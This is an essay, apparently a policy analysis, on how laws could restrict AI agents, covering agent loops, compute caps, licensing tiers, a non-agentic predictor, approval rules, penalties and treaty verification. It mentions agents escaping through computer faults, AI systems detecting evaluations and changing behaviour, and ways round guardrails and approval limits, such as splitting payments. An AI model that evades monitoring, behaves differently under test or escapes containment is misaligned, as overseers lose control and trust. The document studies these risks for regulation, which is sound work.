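The program that turns a model into an agent can be very short. The core of mini-swe-agent, a free coding agent, is about 100 lines long, with a little more code to connect it to a model and a computer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro used it to solve 74% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. SWE-bench uses the same program to compare models, giving each one a command line and a simple loop. A company could remove the features that make its model convenient to connect to other software, but if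 the model can still write correct commands as text, a short program can run them.

If the model runs on the seller's servers, the seller can still see some of what its customers do, because every step of the loop passes through those servers. A long exchange of commands and error messages looks different from a conversation, so a law could require sellers to look for such exchanges and cut off customers who break the rule. Some customers would disguise their requests, but doing so for thousands of tasks a day would take effort.

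The definition of an agent can also leave gaps. Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which prewritten code fixes the sequence of steps, from agents, in which the model directs its own steps. A program that always searches for flights, picks the cheapest and pays for it is a workflow. A law that restricted only agents in this sense would let the program spend the traveller's money without asking her. A drafter who wants to prevent unapproved payments should restrict those payments directly, regardless of who or what chose the steps.

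### Four places to draw the line

A law could restrict a product based on what it does, how its makers trained it, how it combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, or whether its makers can prove they control it. The table applies each criterion to the same four systems.

| Line | Protein-structure predictor | Chatbot | Coding agent | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action without a person's approval | Legal | Legal | Illegal unless a person approves each action | Illegal |
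| No training that rewards effects on the world | Legal | Illegal if people's ratings shaped it | Usually illegal | Legal if it learned only from recorded driving |
| Duties that rise with the combination of properties | Light | Light for GPT-4, heavier for newer models | Heaviest short of a ban | Light or moderate |
| Proof of control before sale | Probably passes | No proof available yet | No proof available yet | Might pass on its driving record |

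The rule about actions is the easiest to check, because an inspector can buy the product and see what it does. But customers can evade it with the loop. It is also too broad. Spam filters delete messages and self-driving cars steer without asking, so the law would need a long list of exemptions. Yet the rule would permit a system that only answers questions, even if it can explain how to make a virus more dangerous. Aguirre would put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it were narrow and passive.

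A restriction could also apply earlier, to how models are trained. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose the design principle that training should never favour a model because of what its answers bring about. A protein predictor trained to match known structures satisfies this principle, but ordinary chatbots violate it because developers reward them for answers that please human raters. A rule based on the principle would therefore outlaw the most widely used AI products in their present form. Its weak point is again the loop, which can turn a model trained only to predict text into an agent. Inspectors would also have to examine training records and decide whether a reward for solving a mathematics problem counts as a reward for an effect on the world.

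Aguirre's line around combined properties exempts the car and the protein predictor because each does one kind of job. A company might try to escape it by building a general system out of narrow parts and registering each part separately. Aguirre favours such composite systems if people can monitor how the parts work together, so his rule would have to apply to the whole assembly as well as the parts.

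Proof of control is the hardest requirement to meet. Programmers can already prove simple properties of quite short programs, according to Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the online version of a chapter from Aguirre's essay. A 100-line scaffold is short enough that a regulator could perhaps demand proof that it never pays without a recorded approval. But the proof would not cover the model, or faults in the computer that runs both. OpenAI's agents escaped in July through computer faults of this kind.

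Where nobody can supply a proof, makers could offer test results. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in *N* hours, testers need about 3*N* hours without a failure. Meeting Tegmark's standard for jet engines, one failure in a million hours, would therefore take three million hours without a failure. A thousand copies of a software agent could complete that in 125 days, which no engine maker could match. However, every new version would restart the count, and the test has to resemble real use. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can detect evaluations and change their behaviour, so a company could test honestly and still not learn how often its system fails in real use.

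### Aguirre's measures

Aguirre would restrict systems that combine certain properties, and he adds limits on computing power because governments can count computation more easily than they can judge autonomy. Companies would report any model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (individual arithmetic operations) to train or that runs at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Training at that speed would reach the 10²⁵ threshold in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. He estimated in early 2025 that reaching that speed would take roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

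Reports would begin as quarterly estimates and eventually become cryptographic certificates attached to each output. The total would include the computation used to produce a model's training data. Otherwise, a company could train a giant model in private, teach a small one to copy its answers and report only the small one. Aguirre leaves a gap, since computation spent on discarded trial models does not count towards the total for the final model.

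Above the reporting thresholds, Aguirre wants hard caps of 10²⁷ FLOP for all the computation that goes into an output and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a system. No trained system had reached the first cap when he wrote. The caps would weaken over time as AI systems came to need less computation. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at recognising images fell 2.5-fold each year. If the same were true of the most capable AI, after three years a training run at the first cap could match what had previously required nearly 16 times as much computation. At that rate, governments would have to lower the cap about a hundredfold over five years to hold abilities steady, which would bring it down to the level where reporting now begins.

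The caps limit how capable AI becomes, but they barely distinguish a tool from an agent, because adding the loop that turns a finished model into an agent requires no further training. Aguirre relies on liability and licences to make that distinction.

His liability rule covers systems that are highly general, capable and autonomous. Liability would be strict, so a victim would not have to prove that anyone was careless. It would also be joint and several, so she could claim the full sum from any responsible company, which could then recover the others' shares from them. Executives and directors would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and a judge could order a dangerous project to stop. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system is small, weak, narrow, passive or demonstrably controllable. The computing threshold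 for "small" would be at most a tenth of the caps.

The definition of "passive" closes much of the loophole that the agent loop opens. A passive system must have very little ability to act or carry out complex tasks alone "even under modest modification". Adding a hundred lines of code is a modest modification, so a chatbot that becomes a competent coding agent that way would lose the protection given to passive systems, even if its maker had sold it only for answering questions. The drawback is that few powerful general models would count as passive. Aguirre suggests training models to be poor at planning or to avoid questions about what to do, but a travel adviser would be worse if it planned poorly and useless if it avoided those questions.

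Liability also has a limit, because a company cannot pay more than it has. A firm worth $100 billion that risks causing $1 trillion of damage faces at most a tenth of the loss. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong instrument for preventing very large harms and wants a five-tier licensing system for them instead.

| Tier | What puts a system there | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
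| RT-0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Guaranteed limit on risk, including an off-switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Above either computing cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

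A safety case is a developer's documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Aguirre classes AlphaFold as strong only in intelligence and GPT-4 as strong only in generality, which puts both in RT-1. A self-driving car is strong in autonomy, and one that drives as well as an expert belongs in RT-2.

Aguirre's proposal could restrict coding agents, which most of their users would not call AGI. He counts a system as strongly autonomous if someone can easily make it perform tasks with many steps, and he gives OpenAI's o3 as an example of strong intelligence. A coding agent built on a later general model could meet all three of his tests and fall into RT-3, which he labels AGI. If regulators applied the tests literally, users would lose these agents until the makers produced guarantees that nobody can yet give, so the proposal could be much stricter than its focus on AGI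 suggests. To spare today's coding agents, a drafter would have to set the threshold for intelligence higher than o3.

### A predictor with no stake in the answer

People would lose less economically from a restriction if they could get more from AI that does not act. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, is trying to build such a system, called Scientist AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe the plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which divides agency into intelligence, affordances (the ability to act on the world) and goal-directedness. Scientist AI is supposed to have a great deal of intelligence, very limited affordances and no goal-directedness.

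Given a question and a possible answer, the system would return the probability that the answer is true. A traveller could ask whether the 9.40 flight will reach Lisbon by noon and get the reply 83%. One component would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would combine them into a probability. The training data would label facts and claims differently. If an airline said that 95% of its flights are punctual, the data would record this as the airline's claim, and the system would have to estimate the true figure. A model trained to continue human text could learn to repeat the claim, and perhaps to imitate the airline's motive for making it.

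The other main principle, which Bengio and his co-authors call consequence invariance, concerns training. If a company rewarded a predictor of flight delays whenever travellers bought a flexible ticket, the predictor could learn to exaggerate delays. Scientist AI would learn only from how well it explains a fixed set of data, so training would not reward exaggeration. It could still predict the effects of its own answers, but training would not favour one effect over another.

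The main result from 2026 is a theorem. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, with its safeguards on, would raise the risk of a specified harm above an agreed limit. They show that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

They group randomly initialised predictors by their distance from the ideal answers. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance that the trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many false answers that all support the same plan, and that *C* is modest because training does not reward such a pattern.

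The proof takes only a few lines once a reader grants that *C* has a limit, so the argument depends on the two numbers, and nobody can calculate either directly. Researchers could disprove a claimed value of *R* by finding many dangerous predictors in one group, but failing to find them would not confirm it. The paper also lists requirements for separating facts from claims but does not give a finished method. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that depends on assumptions, and mentions experiments that would test them. Neither document shows that such a predictor could match the best chatbots.

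Even a perfect predictor could become part of an agent. The 2025 paper concedes that a user could repeatedly ask the predictor what an agent would do to achieve a goal and have a scaffold carry out each answer. This is the main loop Tallinn described in 2011. The paper proposes a guardrail in which the predictor estimates how much each output would raise the chance of harm, and a separate program withholds the output if the increase is too large.

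The guardrail measures how much an output increases the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of harm, and small increases can accumulate. If it blocks anything that adds 0.1 or more, 100 outputs that each add 0.05 will all get through. If their effects add up, the total is 5, which multiplies the odds by 148 and turns a risk of one in 10,000 into about 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest a budget for the whole period of use. The guardrail also protects only people who leave it on. The 2025 paper says that laws and treaties have to deal with the rest.

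LawZero itself is planning for a world with agents. It expects Scientist AI to monitor other companies' agents, and it describes agentic extensions of the predictor as its current research. According to LawZero (2026), Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to the work in September. Anthropic took in about as much every two days in the second quarter of 2026. Public money on that scale can pay for tests of whether the idea works, but it is unlikely to produce a rival to the leading agents soon.

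### Approval for actions that matter

A law could allow agents but require a person to approve only their consequential actions, such as large payments, permanent deletions and messages to outsiders. This would avoid much of the delay that makes approving every step expensive.

If a company's agents perform 10,000 actions a day and a careful review takes two minutes, reviewing every action would occupy about 42 people full time. In the sample of agent actions that Anthropic examined, 0.8% appeared irreversible. If the same share applied here, reviewing only those actions would mean 80 reviews a day, which one person could do in under three hours.

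The smaller number of approval requests makes careful review easier as well as reducing wage costs. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review, so if a law required only a click, reviewers would often click without reading closely. A reviewer with eighty requests a day has time to read each one, but reading helps only if the request states what will happen, including the amount and the recipient, in words the reviewer understands.

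A regulator could also check whether reviewers read the requests they approve. A company could plant requests that a careful person would refuse, such as a payment to a fictitious supplier, and record how many the reviewer approves. One planted request would catch a reviewer who approves everything. Showing that a reviewer refuses at least 95% of planted requests takes about 59 refusals in a row, because a reviewer who refused exactly 95% would do this less than 5% of the time. At two planted requests a day, 59 requests would take a month.

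People will try to get around the list of consequential actions. An agent that needs permission to spend more than €100 can make ten purchases of €90, so the limit should apply to the day's total. Other dangerous steps look harmless at the time, such as copying a password, which deletes nothing and spends no money but may give the agent access to everything else. A list based only on irreversible actions would miss this. The law should therefore cover anything that gives an agent new access, and require companies to keep a record of what their agents did. Only a fifth of the developers in the survey were keeping such records.

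An approval rule of this kind is for ordinary products in ordinary use, where its cost is low enough for most firms to tolerate. It would not keep AI limited to tools, because an agent could still complete most of a task alone, and it would not contain an agent that bypassed the software that requests approval.

### What a penalty has to outweigh

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

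p × F > G

where *p* is the chance of detection, *F* the cost of the penalty and *G* the gain from breaking the rule. An approval rule for a few actions keeps *G* small. A ban on selling agents makes it large, so it needs a much bigger penalty or much better detection.

The European Union's AI Act offers a comparison for penalties, although it does not ban agents. It allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. Even if detection were certain, this fine would not deter a large company whose net gain from agents exceeded 3% of turnover in the year the fine covered. With a 50% chance of detection, it would not deter a company whose net gain exceeded 1.5%.

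Claude Code alone brought in about 13% of Anthropic's revenue early in 2026. If Anthropic kept more than 23 cents of each of those dollars after costs, its gain from selling the agent would exceed 3% of total revenue. The gain would shrink with each customer who would otherwise have bought a chatbot.

Losing access to a market can cost far more. Suppose a region supplies 20% of a company's turnover, the company keeps 40 cents of each dollar it earns there, and the regulator shuts it out for three years. The loss equals 24% of the company's total turnover for one year. The table shows how likely detection must be for each penalty to deter.

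| Net gain from agents, as a share of turnover | Fine of 3% | Exclusion costing 24% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Above 33% | Above 4% |
| 2% | Above 67% | Above 8% |
| 5% | No chance is high enough | Above 21% |
| 10% | No chance is high enough | Above 42% |

A small country cannot make this threat. If it supplied 2% of the company's turnover, the same exclusion would cost 2.4%, less than the fine. A large market can make it, but exclusion would also take the product away from its own firms and citizens, so companies may doubt that its government would go through with it. A government is more likely to carry out a threat to suspend one product for six months than one to expel a supplier that half its hospitals use.

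The chance of detection varies as much as the penalty. A regulator can find a publicly sold agent by buying it. To find an agent that a company uses only in its own laboratory, inspectors would depend on records, audits and employees willing to talk. The July incidents happened in laboratories, so the uses that worry campaigners most are also the hardest to detect.

### Published models

An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If a law stopped companies from selling agents but still allowed weights to be published, customers could have similar agents within months by adding an agent loop to a downloaded model.

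Safeguards also hold up poorly once a model's weights are published, because users can train them away. Aguirre would not exempt open-weight models, and would have regulators assume that people will remove any safeguard they can. This would in effect ban publishing anything in tier RT-3, because users could remove any off-switch built into a published file. He acknowledges the drawback that fewer organisations would control powerful AI, but doubts that open models would spread that power much, pointing out that open-source operating systems have not displaced Microsoft, Apple and Google.

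Such a ban cannot recall models that are already public. By Aguirre's count, the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to entry into effect. If a new law took as long and public models stayed four months behind the best ones, the public would by then have copies of models more than three years ahead of today's best.

A hobbyist may be able to run one agent at home, but a firm that wants thousands working at once has to own or rent a data centre, and Aguirre's reporting rules would bring the larger clusters to a regulator's attention. A restriction might therefore hold among large companies even if many individuals ignored it. That would keep agents from taking over most commercial work, but it would not be enough if a single agent on a small cluster could cause a catastrophe.

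### What one country can verify about another

Rival states that agreed to a restriction would each want to check that the other was complying. Aguirre relies on the hardware for this, because very few companies can make it. ASML alone builds the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and TSMC makes the great majority of those chips. His plan starts with an American pause on training runs above the cap, which the United States could lift if other countries refused to follow. An agreement among chip-making countries would come next, with an international agency to monitor it and export controls against countries that stayed out.

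The chips would do part of the monitoring. Each could hold a secret key for signing messages, and its response time limits how far away it can be. Light travels about 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that responds within that time is at most 1,500 kilometres from the station that sent the request. Chips could also block connections to chips outside an approved group, or stop after a set amount of computation until they received a new licence.

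All of this can verify where the chips are and how much they compute, but not whether anyone approved a model's actions beforehand. Two governments could check a limit on the size of AI systems far more easily than a tool-only restriction, and each would have reason to suspect the other of running agents on permitted computers. A treaty might have to rely on the size limit and leave approval rules to each country.

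### Three earlier restrictions

The United States banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933. People could still drink alcohol they already had, and demand remained high. Some grape growers sold bricks of concentrated juice with a warning against the exact steps that would turn them into wine. If a company sold a model as a tool with a notice against connecting it to a loop, the notice would likewise show customers how to get around the restriction. But governments could monitor the supply of leading models more easily than the supply of alcohol, because only a few companies can train such models, while anyone can ferment fruit. This advantage would last only until one of those companies published its model's weights.

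The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has done much better. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), profitable chemicals in refrigerators and aerosols that destroy the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations has joined. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which removed much of the advantage of doing so. Violations could also be detected by measuring the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. Agents can't be detected this way. CFC manufacturers also had close substitutes to sell, as with leaded petrol, but there is no close substitute for a booking agent.

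Aviation offers a closer parallel to an approval rule. American regulations require at least two pilots on an airliner, although an autopilot flies most of the route and airlines would save money with one pilot. The rule has lasted for decades in a competitive industry. But it is easier to enforce than an approval rule would be, because regulators can count pilots and aircraft but not the copies of a short program. Pilots also risk their own lives if they stop paying attention, whereas a clerk who approves an agent's payments without reading them is in no physical danger.
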